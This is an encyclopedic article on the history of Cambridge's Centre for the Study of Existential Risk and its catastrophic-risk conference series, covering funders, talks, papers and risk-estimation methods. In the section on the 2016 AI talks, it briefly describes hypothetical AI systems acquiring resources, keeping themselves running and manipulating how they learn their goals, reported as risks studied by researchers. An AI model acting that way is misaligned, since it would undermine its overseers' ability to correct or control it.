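# The Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk, 2016 to 2026

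## What the conference is and why it was started

The Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR) is an academic meeting about threats that could kill much of humanity or end civilisation, such as engineered pandemics, nuclear war, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. The University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) has run it roughly every two years since 2016. CSER describes the audience as researchers and policymakers working on the greatest risks facing humanity.

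The early conferences were small and invitation-only. *Outside Jesus College, Cambridge, April 2018* (2018) is a blog post by one of the around eighty people CSER invited that year. CSER kept the 2020 conference invitation-only even after moving it online. By 2024 CSER was selling tickets, which ran out, and inviting students and practitioners to submit work. For 2026 a standard place cost £120 and a student place £60.

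### The centre behind the conference

The idea for CSER came out of a taxi ride in Copenhagen in 2011. According to *Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden, 2015), the philosopher Huw Price was on his way to a conference dinner and sat next to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who told him he now spent much of his time trying to persuade people to take the risk from AI seriously. Price later talked to the astronomer Martin Rees, whose book *Our Final Century* (2003) was about threats to humanity's future. Price and Rees arranged for Tallinn to give a public lecture in Cambridge, where the three met and agreed to set up a centre. Price dates its start to the launch of a website in June 2012.

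The first worry was AI, but under Rees's influence CSER soon also took on synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate). The conference has been as broad since its first edition.

For about three years CSER was mostly a name and a list of distinguished advisers, including Stephen Hawking. Price told Hebden that the list was meant to counter "any perception of flakiness" around the subject. Money was harder to get than advisers. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who joined in November 2012 to build the organisation up, said people wrongly assume that a university will fund a centre once it has famous names attached. In April 2015 the centre still had no physical existence. Its first postdoctoral researchers started that September, according to CSER's *About us* page, and the first conference followed in 2016.

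CSER says its purpose is to study and mitigate risks that could lead to human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. Since 2023 it has belonged to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, alongside two centres that work on AI, the Centre for Human-inspired AI and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Its director is S. M. Amadae, a political scientist from the University of Helsinki who works on nuclear war, climate change and the effect of AI on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks. She arrived in March 2025, according to the institute's *Sonja Amadae* page.

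The centre's position in the university has been less secure than its reputation suggests. Amadae's predecessor, the historian Matthew Connelly, left for a post at Columbia University after about a year and a half. CSER's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024), the advertisement for a successor, offered an initial one-year term, with the case for a permanent post depending on the success of a new master's degree in global risk and resilience. The degree seems to have gone well. Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) reports a first cohort of about thirty students from fourteen countries and a PhD programme due to open in autumn 2027.

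### Two kinds of risk, and why they are hard to study

A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a planetary scale. An existential risk is a global catastrophic risk that threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for future development. These definitions derive from work by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, who used the broader term "earth-originating intelligent life" instead of "humanity". *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's introduction to a 2018 special issue of the journal *Futures*, uses both definitions.

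A global catastrophe is existential if humanity cannot recover from it. Around 70,000 years ago the human population may have fallen to between three and ten thousand people, possibly after a supervolcano erupted, though researchers dispute both the timing and the volcano's role. If that happened, it was a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because the survivors' descendants spread across the planet. The collapse of civilisation, which CSER's statement of purpose lists alongside extinction, could belong to either class, depending on whether anybody was able to rebuild afterwards. That is very hard to judge in advance, which is one reason researchers tend to take the two classes together.

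Catastrophic events are rare or have never happened, so researchers have little data and few past cases to learn from. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh argue that human societies are now so interconnected, and their technologies so powerful, that humanity's past survival is no longer a reason to expect it to continue. People also create many of the dangers, which change as technology and society change, so even a good estimate can go out of date.

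In early 2015, for example, CSER hosted a debate about research on the H5N1 bird flu virus. Researchers in the Netherlands and the United States had altered the virus so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used in place of humans in flu research. The Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch estimated the expected death toll by combining the low chance that such a virus would escape from a laboratory with the size of the pandemic that might follow, which could kill more than a billion people. He arrived at a figure of at least 2,000 deaths for every year that one laboratory did the work. He told Hebden that the research would be too dangerous even if his estimate were off by a factor of 1,000. If it were too high by that much, the toll would be two deaths per laboratory per year. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist and a co-author of one of the original studies,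 replied that without such research nobody could tell whether it was worth spending millions to prepare for a pandemic that might arise naturally.

The calculation only multiplies a probability by a number of deaths, but both figures are estimates because there is no series of engineered flu pandemics to count. Smith's reply depended on a figure that is even harder to estimate, the number of deaths that the knowledge might prevent. Getting any further would take an epidemiologist, a virologist, an expert on how laboratories fail and an expert on how governments stockpile medicines, and such people seldom attend the same conferences.

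Most centres focus on a single danger, and Physics Today counts CSER among only a handful that address several existential risks at once. Amadae argues for the broader approach because the consequences overlap. A volcanic eruption, a changing climate and a nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause) can all lead to food shortages, and a measure that builds resilience against one may help with the others. This argument is persuasive for limiting harm that spreads through food supplies or infrastructure, but it is weaker for prevention, since measures that prevent nuclear war will not stop a volcano from erupting.

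### The field before 2016

Specialists had studied many of the individual threats for years before researchers began to treat them as a single class. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh trace that change to Rees's book in 2003. They date the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's group at Oxford, to the same year, although its founding is usually dated to 2005. They then list the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2011), CSER and the Global Challenges Foundation (both 2012), Kyoto University's Global Survivability Institute (2013), the Future of Life Institute (2014) and a group in Freiburg working on the law and governance of existential risk (2016).

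When CSER announced its first conference, it said the field had grown rapidly over the previous five years. The dates support this, since five of those seven organisations appeared between 2011 and 2014. The number of institutes can make a field look larger than it is, though. CSER is listed from 2012 but had no postdoctoral researcher until 2015. Governments also showed a few signs of interest. For example, the 2014 annual report of the UK government's chief scientific adviser included a chapter on existential risk.

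The Cambridge series had a forerunner in Oxford, where the Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks in 2008. The institute's programme, *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference*, lists 21 lectures under four headings: contexts, hostile acts, nature and unintended consequences. Three speakers covered comets, asteroids and other threats from space. Others covered nuclear terrorism, the influenza pandemic of 1918, molecular manufacturing, insurance, and the mental biases that affect how people think about the end of the world. Only one lecture had AI in its title, "(Artificial) Intelligence: The Wild Card", by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. In 2016, CSER devoted one full day of its three-day conference to AI.

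Some of the Oxford programme would have fitted easily into the later series. Rafaela Hillerbrand, Toby Ord and Anders Sandberg lectured on how to reason about low-probability, high-stakes risks, and Sandberg later spoke at CCCR 2020 and CCCR 2024. But the field barely existed in 2008, and judging by the titles, nobody in Oxford lectured on who was working in it, who was missing from it, or where its effort should go.

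### The case for a conference, and who paid for it

In its announcement of the 2016 conference, CSER used Tallinn's phrase "xrisk ecosystem" for the researchers and others who were concerned about the hazards of powerful new technologies. The conference was meant to bring these people together to consider where to direct their efforts over the rest of the decade and beyond.

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, writing afterwards, emphasised another key motive, which was to broaden the research and connect it with other kinds of expertise. They wanted stronger links with the established communities working on particular global risks, and with those concerned with disaster response and with risk analysis, communication and governance. In their view, existential risk researchers needed these communities' help to work out which dangers could become global, how each threat relates to the others, and where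 intervention might be useful, but the existing links were too weak.

Reuniting people who already share a worry calls for a different guest list from drawing in flood planners or chemical weapons lawyers. CSER has claimed both aims ever since. In its report on the 2018 conference, it described the event as serving the existential risk community and helping to "establish and maintain the connections" with other communities. The second aim is harder because outsiders have careers and conferences of their own. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the outward-looking rationale after the first conference. He was also CSER's executive director and had sat on the organising committee, so this is an insider's account.

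The conference's main funder was the Templeton World Charity Foundation, one of the philanthropies founded by the investor John Templeton. It supported the first conference as part of a CSER research programme called Managing Extreme Technological Risks. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit concerned with existential risk, and the Hauser-Raspe Foundation gave smaller sums. The three days of the 2016 conference covered AI, the environment and bioengineering, the three kinds of risk that CSER studied, which suggests that the event was partly a way to publicise the centre's own research. Templeton also funded the 2018 conference under the same programme, according to CSER's *CCCR 2018* page, and the 2020 conference through a grant for a successor project, A Science of Global Risk.

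One foundation therefore supported each of the first three editions. The conference had other close ties to its funders. Victoria Krakovna of the Future of Life Institute sat on the organising committee and gave a keynote lecture at the 2016 conference, which her institute helped to fund. Such overlap was probably hard to avoid in a field with so few organisations, and nothing suggests that it was improper. But money from these funders is poor evidence that anyone outside this group had been persuaded.

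### The six editions

CSER, the organiser, wrote most of the surviving record of the series. It credits the conference in particular with having "fostered a global, interdisciplinary community". Few outside accounts exist to check such a statement, so dates and places are easier to trust than claims of influence. For 2018 there are the guest's blog post and a listing by IIASA, an Austrian research institute, titled *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR) 2018*, which gives the venue and the four themes.

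| Edition | Date | Venue or format | Theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCCR 2016 | 2016, over three days | Cambridge | AI, environmental risks and bioengineering; where the field should direct its efforts |
| CCCR 2018 | 17–18 April 2018 | Jesus College, Cambridge | Challenges for researchers: evaluation, evidence, scope and communication |
| CCCR 2020 | 16–19 November 2020 | Online, by invitation | "2020 Hindsight: Our Final Century Revisited" |
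| CCCR 2022 | 19–21 April 2022 | Jesus College, Cambridge | Future risks, real catastrophes and effective global responses |
| CCCR 2024 | 17–18 September 2024 | In person, central Cambridge | Systemic risk, history, emerging hazards, disaster risk reduction and intergovernmental governance |
| CCCR 2026 | 17–18 September 2026 (as announced) | Magdalene College, Cambridge | Governance, with sessions on climate breakdown, technology and AI, and health security |

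Two dates are in circulation for the 2020 conference. CSER first planned it for 6–7 April 2020. CSER (2020) marked it as postponed in a progress report that staff had drafted in February and partly updated as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. CSER then planned a four-day online event for November, and its *Cartoons from our 2020 conference* (2020), a page from that December, confirms that the event took place on 16–19 November. The 2026 details come from the University of Cambridge's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk (CCCR), 17-18 September 2026* (2026), a booking page published before the event.

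## The 2016 conference and the journal issue that followed

CSER held its first conference at Clare College, Cambridge, from 12 to 14 December 2016. It gave one day to machine intelligence, one to "depreciation of earth systems" (biodiversity loss, climate change and other environmental damage) and one to bioengineering. All three days addressed what researchers knew about the risks and how to reduce them, what they could learn from the way academics, companies and governments had dealt with them, and what the people working on them should do next.

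Researchers without an invitation could apply to present a paper in sessions on the second day. CRASSH (2016), Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities, advertised an open call to graduate students and early and mid-career researchers from any field. Applicants had until 18 October to send an abstract of at least 500 words on one of the three subjects.

The CRASSH notice used Tallinn's phrase "xrisk ecosystem" and addressed a single, existing community. Cambridge Global Food Security (2016), another of the university's research centres, carried a notice that left out the phrase and described "a thriving set of communities" that still had much to learn from one another, including security researchers and governance specialists. This version probably suited food scientists better, since few of them would have thought of themselves as part of an xrisk ecosystem.

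Of the thirteen keynote speakers CSER names, only Price, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Krakovna represented organisations devoted to existential risk. The others included Claire Craig, director of science policy at the Royal Society, Rowan Douglas of the insurance broker Willis Towers Watson, the climate physicist Tim Palmer and the ecologist Peter Kareiva. Judging by the titles of the recordings CSER put online, the bioengineering talks were largely about how scientists and governments should behave. Jo Husbands of the US National Academies spoke on attempts to limit "dual use" research, which is useful work that someone could also use to cause harm. Zabta Shinwari of the Pakistan Academy of Sciences spoke on teaching responsible conduct to young researchers.

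### The talks on AI

Krakovna gave a talk titled "AI Safety: Past, Present, Future". Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, spoke on "The Limits of AI". Both wrote about their views around that time, Walsh in a paper from ten months before the conference and Krakovna in slides and in a blog post from two weeks after it.

Krakovna (2014) had described the danger from advanced AI as "competence, not malice" in the slides *AI risk*. If a system's goal leaves out something people care about, the system may push that thing to an extreme, because nothing in the goal counts against doing so. Almost any goal also gives a system reason to acquire resources and keep itself running. Krakovna did not think such systems were imminent, and saw that as a reason to do the research early.

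By the end of 2016 there was a little research to report. Krakovna (2016), in *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, described six papers on long-term safety from a machine learning conference with almost 6,000 attendees. Most of them concerned inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system works out what a person wants from what the person does. In one, a human teaches a robot to make coffee by giving demonstrations chosen to be instructive. Another examined whether a system that learns its goal while pursuing it would have an incentive to manipulate the learning process. Krakovna called the approach promising but wanted more variety. A month later Krakovna (2017), in *Highlights from Asilomar workshop on Beneficial AI*, reported a problem raised by the researcher Owain Evans. People act inconsistently and make mistakes, so a system that assumes their behaviour always reflects what they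 want will learn the wrong goal.

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) doubted the idea of a technological singularity. He defined it as the point at which a machine can redesign itself to become more intelligent, after which its intelligence grows exponentially and soon exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He expected superhuman AI within 30 or 40 years, but thought people would build it through slow and painful work.

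He gave six arguments, and the one about diminishing returns is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a machine starts with an intelligence of 1 and its first redesign adds 1/2. If every redesign multiplies the total by 1.5, the total is above 57 after ten redesigns. But if each redesign adds only half as much as the one before, the gains are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the total never reaches 2.

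Walsh put most weight on a different argument, that being good at a task is not the same as being good at getting better. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but better speech recognition had done nothing to improve deep learning. People had made those improvements. His other arguments were shorter:

- Speed alone does not make a mind more intelligent. A dog that thought faster still would not play chess.
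- Human intelligence is one point on a long spectrum, and there is no reason why passing it should set off runaway growth.
- Intelligence may have limits, as the speed of light limits travel.
- Some problems grow harder faster than even exponentially growing computers can keep up with.

These arguments show that a singularity is not inevitable, but not that it is improbable. The ceiling in the numerical example depends on the size of the first gain and how fast the gains shrink, and Walsh estimated neither. He also conceded that human intelligence may be far below the limit, so a machine could stop improving and still be far more intelligent than people. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, examined all six arguments and reached similar conclusions, but thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

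The claim that only people improve the algorithms has become the least accurate. AI systems now write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of their research. Whether that leads to runaway growth is still disputed.

### The special issue of *Futures*

In 2018 the journal *Futures* published a special issue on research into catastrophic and existential risk, edited by Adrian Currie of CSER. CSER counts fifteen papers, including the editorial, and says that many of them began as presentations at the conference. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh also say that many did, but do not list them. Craig, Husbands and Kareiva each contributed a paper on a subject close to that of their talk.

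Neither of the AI speakers contributed a paper to the journal issue, and none of its papers has AI in the title, although the subject had taken up a third of the conference. One likely reason is that AI safety researchers mostly published at computer science conferences like the one Krakovna wrote about.

The papers range from Korean urban planning to criminal prosecutions after disasters. Craig observed that politicians worry about failing to act when they should have, while scientists worry more about reporting a finding that turns out to be wrong. Husbands wanted scientists to consider the possible misuse of their work as part of their ordinary responsibilities. John Halstead asked whether research into cooling the planet with reflective particles in the stratosphere would raise or lower existential risk, and found a plausible case for each answer but no clear way to weigh them.

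Several contributors thought the field paid too much attention to sudden disasters such as asteroid strikes. Kareiva and Valerie Carranza, for example, worried more that ecologists know little about what happens when several stresses on an ecosystem amplify one another.

### Boring apocalypses

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a reprint of the paper that they presented at the conference, turned this worry into a general argument. Most researchers had looked for single events that could kill everybody more or less at once. But past civilisations often declined slowly, as several problems fed on one another, and even a small shock could then tip a weakened society into collapse. Liu and colleagues thought that modern civilisation could end in the same undramatic way. Their alternative borrows a formula from disaster studies:

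Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of harm. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to the hazard, and exposure is the extent to which the two meet. A strong earthquake is a hazard and buildings that collapse when the ground shakes are a vulnerability, but a city full of such buildings is exposed only if it is in an earthquake zone. The paper assigns no numbers to the terms in the formula. Thinking of them as multiplied together is still useful, because then sharply reducing any one of them reduces the whole risk. A government that can't stop earthquakes can still reduce the risk from them by changing its building code. The paper makes an exception for a few hazards so large that vulnerability and exposure don't matter, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable.

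They sort vulnerabilities by how they arise. Some come with being human, such as the need for a constant supply of food and air. Others exist because nobody acted, as with the lack of an asteroid defence, or because people acted carelessly. For example, farmers around the world have come to rely on a few uniform staple crops, which an engineered disease could destroy. Governments also keep some vulnerabilities on purpose. A state that keeps its nuclear missiles ready to launch at the first warning accepts a higher risk of starting a war by accident because it thinks this readiness deters its enemies.

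AI is one of their main examples. Most research on AI risk at the time was about a superintelligent machine whose goals differed from humanity's. Liu and colleagues agreed that this mattered, but pointed out that much weaker systems could also contribute to a catastrophe. AI surveillance might catch somebody engineering a pandemic. It could also help a totalitarian government find its opponents, or reveal the hidden nuclear weapons on which deterrence depends. Unemployment and automated propaganda would not end civilisation by themselves, but they could damage trust so badly that countries would stop cooperating against the larger risks.

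This approach is too broad, because almost anything can count as a vulnerability. The paper includes greeting customs that bring people close together, high birth rates and security flaws in Intel's chips, but gives no way to rank them. It suggests that slow routes to disaster may be more probable than sudden ones, but gives no estimate. A government with a limited budget could use the paper to find many vulnerabilities it had overlooked, but not to decide which to fix first.

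### Classifying risks by how they do harm

*Classifying global catastrophic risks*, by Avin, Wintle and four colleagues, all at CSER, breaks a scenario down into three parts: the critical system that fails, the way the harm spreads around the world, and the failure to prevent or limit it. A critical system is one whose disruption beyond a certain point could greatly reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Examples in the paper include the carbon cycle, the human body, food supply and healthcare.

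In a pandemic that begins when a virus escapes from a laboratory, the critical system is the human body, and health services may fail too if enough people fall ill. The virus spreads by copying itself, and it travels quickly because it can move through the air and airports connect every continent. Prevention could have failed at several levels. A technician may have lacked skill or misjudged the danger, the laboratory may have had too few staff or the wrong incentives, and there may have been no international body monitoring it or enforcing rules.

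Suppose instead that the pandemic came from animals, in a country that had spent too little on veterinary surveillance. The critical system and the means of spread would be much the same, but a government would have to do something completely different to prevent the next pandemic.

The scheme also helps to find measures that work against several threats, an overlap that Amadae gives as a reason to study the threats together. For example, a way of producing food without much sunlight might look like a better investment when supervolcanoes and nuclear wars are considered along with asteroids, since all three could dim the sun. Avin and colleagues add that a measure that works against many risks is not automatically a priority, since its cost, its effectiveness and the probability of each risk also matter.

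"Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks" sorts eight scenarios, including weaponised AI, by critical system and means of spread. It does not sort them by failure of prevention, because each scenario has many versions, as the pandemic does. This is a gap, since failures of prevention are what governments can most directly correct. The paper gives the example of the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011. The authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it, and a table of critical systems and means of spread would not show that conflict of interest.

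### Whether general AI was a distraction

Christine Aicardi and colleagues wrote in the special issue about foresight and ethics in the Human Brain Project, a large European neuroscience programme. They called speculation about general AI, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's, "somewhat premature". They said it diverted attention from more pressing social and ethical issues raised by specialised AI systems, which were already spreading and improving quickly.

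In their introduction, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh agreed that focusing too strongly on some risks can blind researchers to others, but they replied that attention to different risks "needn't be a zero-sum game". A thriving field could study both sudden and slow catastrophes, and both near-term and more theoretical threats. They also thought that work on technologies in development could help with later dangers, because it encourages people to think about where a technology is going and brings in the right expertise.

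The first part of this reply is true of a growing field, which can hire people to work on both subjects. It is less convincing about politics and the press, where time is short and one subject often pushes out another. The second part is stronger, because it gives people who care mainly about the distant danger a reason to work on the present one. Neither part includes evidence about where attention was going, though at least in the special issue, general AI had not crowded out much.

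Aicardi and colleagues charged that thinking about general AI in 2018 was premature and that it drew effort away from work on the harms of specialised systems. The first charge is hard to maintain after the progress of the past decade, but the second could have been right even if general AI had arrived in 2019.

### A parliamentary group for future generations

The clearest political result came from a paper by three Cambridge students. Jones, O'Brien and Ryan (2018), in *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making*, recommended that members of the UK Parliament form an all-party parliamentary group (APPG) on future generations. An APPG is an informal group of members of both Houses who share an interest in a topic. It has official recognition but no formal powers or funding. The students also made four more ambitious proposals:

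- a legal duty to describe the long-term risks of every government bill
- an expert advisory panel drawn from research institutes and think tanks
- rights for future generations in any future British Bill of Rights
- eventually, a formal select committee

The students set up the group with CSER's support in October 2017 and launched it in January 2018, shortly before the paper's official publication date of 1 February. The Intergenerational Foundation, a think tank, names Natalie Jones and Tildy Stokes as the leaders in its account of the launch, *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations* (2018), and remarks on how many young people came. CSER hosted the secretariat for the first year.

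At first the group mainly held events, five of them on managing technological risks. The dispute about general AI also came up in a discussion recorded in the APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks*. The computer scientist Edward Felten argued there that AI would most likely continue to develop as a set of narrow systems, without an intelligence explosion. John Bird, a member of the House of Lords who became co-chair in 2019, led a campaign for a Future Generations Bill, whose draft included some of the students' recommendations.

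The fullest account of the results is *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective* (2025) by Sam, who writes as weeatquince and ran the group's secretariat from 2019 to early 2021. Membership grew from 23 parliamentarians in March 2019 to 100 in January 2021. The group's main achievements, according to the retrospective, include a House of Lords committee on risk management, a government commitment to review how it assesses risks, and a Scottish Government plan for a Future Generations Commissioner.

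Five years on, the results were mixed. The government's public register of national risks had become more detailed and covered a longer period for some risks, but it still left out supervolcanoes and AI. Scotland had made little progress towards a commissioner. Sam estimated that the group did 50% of the outside work behind the Lords committee and the government's commitment. For the Scottish plan, Sam cut the group's share from 95% to 45% and its importance from medium to low. These are self-assessments and deserve some scepticism, but the revisions are mostly unfavourable to Sam. The group's long inquiry into long-term policymaking, launched in 2019, remained unpublished.

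By 2024 one person was running the secretariat, and when a family emergency called her away, the group had no money to hire cover. It lost its registration in March 2024, then registered again and resumed its events in November 2025.

Published accounts connect the group more clearly with the students' research than with the conference. FDSD's *All parties for tomorrow*, an April 2018 article by a foundation concerned with democracy and sustainable development, traces the group in large part to the students' paper. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* quotes the group's coordinator as saying that the group would not exist without CSER's research. This document is a case study for the Research Excellence Framework, the national assessment that helps determine universities' public funding, so the university had every reason to claim as much credit as it could. Yet it credits the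 paper and CSER's researchers, and counts CSER's conferences separately, as part of building the field.

The conference therefore had only a small demonstrable role, which was helping to produce the journal issue in which the paper appeared. But Jones was already a research affiliate of CSER, CSER researchers supervised the paper, and the group was operating before the journal published it. The students could probably have done all of this without the conference.

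## The 2018 and 2020 conferences on how to study catastrophic risk

CSER organised its 2016 programme by hazard. For the second conference, in April 2018, it chose four problems that researchers face whatever hazard they study. CSER's *Introduction to the 2018 Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk* (2019), which presents Catherine Rhodes's opening talk, lists them as evaluation and impact (deciding which measures are worth taking), evidence (coping with a lack of data), scope and focus (settling which dangers the field should cover), and communication (explaining all this to other people).

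The roughly eighty guests heard talks in the mornings and chose one of two workshops each afternoon. Outsiders could contribute more easily to problems of method, since someone who models flood losses can help with evaluation without knowing anything about engineered viruses. CSER asked Stefan Hochrainer-Stigler, who studies disaster risk at IIASA, to help with evaluation. IIASA described the final goal as exploring how to establish a new interdisciplinary sub-field for extreme technological risks.

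### Discounting and the average future

Matthew Rendall, a political theorist at the University of Nottingham, spoke on discounting, the practice of giving future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. Economists often defend it by arguing that people in the future will probably be richer, so an extra pound will matter less to them. Rendall, who published his argument in the journal *Ethics* in 2019, replied that they may be richer only on average. Applying the average to every possible future is an ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that what is true of a group is true of each member.

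Suppose there is a 90% chance that people in 2100 will have four times today's income, and a 10% chance that a catastrophe will leave them with half of it. On average they will be 3.65 times as rich. If the value of an extra pound halves when income doubles, an economist who uses the average will count £100 in 2100 as worth about £27 today. But a food reserve used only after the catastrophe would help people half as rich as people today, for whom £100 would do as much good as £200 does now. Using the average therefore undervalues the reserve by a factor of about seven.

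Martin Rees had objected to discounting on moral grounds in a lecture that the New Statesman published in 2014. He said that standard discount rates in effect write off whatever happens after 2050, and that a lower rate would avoid discriminating between people by date of birth. An economist can reject that moral premise, but Rendall's argument is harder to dismiss because it starts from the economist's own reason for discounting. It still depends on the probability of the catastrophe, and the 10% in the example is invented.

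### Estimating the probability of something that has never happened

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute talked about making the most of limited evidence. The talk drew on a paper from the month before, *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, by Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018). They modelled the different ways a nuclear war could begin and, as a first step towards a probability, compiled 60 historical incidents that might have turned into one. They did not give a figure because, they explained, it would take more detailed analysis than one paper can provide.

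A crude estimate from their list shows the difficulty. If all 60 incidents fell in the 73 years from 1945 to 2018 and none led to nuclear war, there were about 0.82 incidents a year. The chance that any one incident leads to war is harder to estimate, because the record contains no such cases. A standard method in this situation is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary war and one imaginary escape to the record. This gives a chance of 1 in 62 per incident, or about 1.3% a year.

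Other assumptions fit the same record:

| Chance that an incident leads to war | Chance of surviving 60 incidents | Risk per year | Risk per century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 0.008% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 62 | 38% | 1.3% | 73% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | 4% | 98% |

The last row looks doubtful given the record, but the record isn't enough to choose between the first two rows, which differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

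Finding more incidents wouldn't improve the estimate much. If historians found another 60, Laplace's rule would halve the estimated danger of each one, but there would be twice as many, so the annual figure would stay at 1.3%. That is close to one divided by 73, so the list, used this way, adds almost nothing to the fact that 73 years have passed without a nuclear war. The calculation also treats a brief computer error as just as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, and assumes that the Cold War and the decades after it were alike.

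To do better, researchers have to break the event into steps. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, did this for a war that starts because the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram of the smaller failures that would together produce the disaster, and assumed that some of those failures occur at random at a steady average rate. Researchers can count past false alarms, but no leader has ever launched missiles in response to one, so that step still depends on judgement. Readers can at least see where that judgement enters and dispute it.

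Baum (2018), in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, argued that the risk of nuclear war is worth estimating despite the difficulty, because governments trade one risk against another when they make decisions about disarmament or about keeping missiles ready to launch. They make this trade-off even if they refuse to estimate either risk.

SJ Beard of CSER spoke about the methods and evidence behind such probabilities, and later reviewed them in a paper with Thomas Rowe and James Fox. According to the abstract, which CSER reprinted in its early 2020 progress report, they found no single best method. They also found that existential risk researchers often repeat figures from poor applications of a method when better ones exist.

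CSER was meanwhile working on the opposite problem: there was too much literature for anyone to read. In the first ten months of a project to build a continually updated bibliography, CSER had 51 people screen 10,001 abstracts and used their decisions to partly automate the screening with machine learning. This makes relevant studies easier to find, but it can't make up for the lack of data on nuclear wars.

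### Unsexy risks and honest warnings

Karin Kuhlemann of University College London divided catastrophic risks into "sexy" and "unsexy" ones. A sexy risk, such as an asteroid strike, happens suddenly and has an obvious group of experts to study it. An unsexy risk builds up gradually through ordinary behaviour and falls between disciplines. Because each year is only slightly worse than the last, people adjust to the change and stop noticing it, an effect known as creeping normalcy. Kuhlemann's main example was overpopulation, and another was the disappearance of insects.

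The first conference's idea of slow "boring apocalypses" was a claim about how civilisations end. Kuhlemann added an explanation of why researchers overlook them. But the labels are hard to apply. One guest came away thinking of climate change as a "sexy" risk, although it is gradual and crosses many disciplines. Perhaps it seemed sexy because it had become famous. If fame is enough to make a risk sexy, the distinction describes public attention in a given year more than the risk itself.

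Peter Ho, a former head of Singapore's civil service, spoke about "black elephants", dangers that everybody can see but nobody deals with, and that officials afterwards describe as unforeseeable. The term combines the black swan, a shock that nobody foresaw, with the elephant in the room.

Alexandra Freeman, who ran Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication, spoke on how to communicate existential risks responsibly. The centre's guiding rule was to inform people without trying to persuade them, even when a communicator might want to frighten them into action. In practice this means giving the uncertainty along with the number, saying how good the evidence is, and including facts that weaken the case for acting.

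Rees, by contrast, urged scientists to enlist "charismatic individuals and the media" to change the public mindset, because politicians won't prioritise distant threats unless voters demand it. He made this case in the preface to *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), a book that grew out of the 2020 conference. He is probably right about politicians, but Freeman's rule is safer for a field whose probability estimates are as weak as the nuclear example suggests, since a campaign built on a shaky figure can lose its audience when the figure changes.

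### The report on the 2018 conference

CSER published its report on the conference more than a year later. Beard and Rhodes concluded that the event had let researchers tackle practical challenges, learn from other disciplines and identify what they were already doing well. Six colleagues from the centre contributed to the report, so this is the hosts' assessment of their own conference.

A second report from the same period, on what drives global catastrophic risk, was much harsher. According to CSER's published summary, research in the field had not made enough progress towards a shared method. The report recommended moving away from a focus on hazards and learning from disaster risk reduction, the established policy field for preventing disasters and limiting their harm. It also said that a committed funder could transform the discipline, and that the Global Challenges Foundation was in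 a "uniquely strong position" to do so. Researchers who depend on grants have an obvious interest in making that last point. Their criticism of the field's methods is more credible because it reflected badly on them.

### *Our Final Century* and the 2020 conference

The COVID-19 pandemic delayed the third conference from April to November 2020 and moved it online. Rees gave a keynote lecture, and fifteen other speakers took part in seven sessions, each on a theme from his 2003 book *Our Final Century*. According to CSER's *Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk 2020*, the organisers kept numbers low even online to leave room for discussion.

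Rees summarised the book in the New Statesman lecture. The Earth has existed for 45 million centuries, and this is the first in which one species can determine the fate of the biosphere. Rees did not expect humanity to wipe itself out, but thought it would be lucky to avoid devastating setbacks. More people were demanding more resources, and new technology was exposing them to new dangers. Rees had wanted the title to end with a question mark, but the British publisher removed it and the American one changed "Century" to "Hour", an example of the problem Freeman faced.

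The book's best-known claim is that humanity has only a 50% chance of reaching 2100 without a truly global catastrophe. CSER's *50/50*, the page for the session on this forecast, notes that other scholars have made similar predictions without any sign of agreement, and asks whether they should make them at all. It also raises the more basic question of what sort of event they should predict.

In the 2023 book, Beard and colleagues note that one earlier report set the threshold for a global catastrophe at the loss of 10% of the world's population, which would now be about 800 million people. A chapter in the same book sets it at one million deaths. COVID-19 had killed more than a million people by November 2020, so Rees's catastrophe had happened 80 years early by the lower threshold but was far from happening by the higher one.

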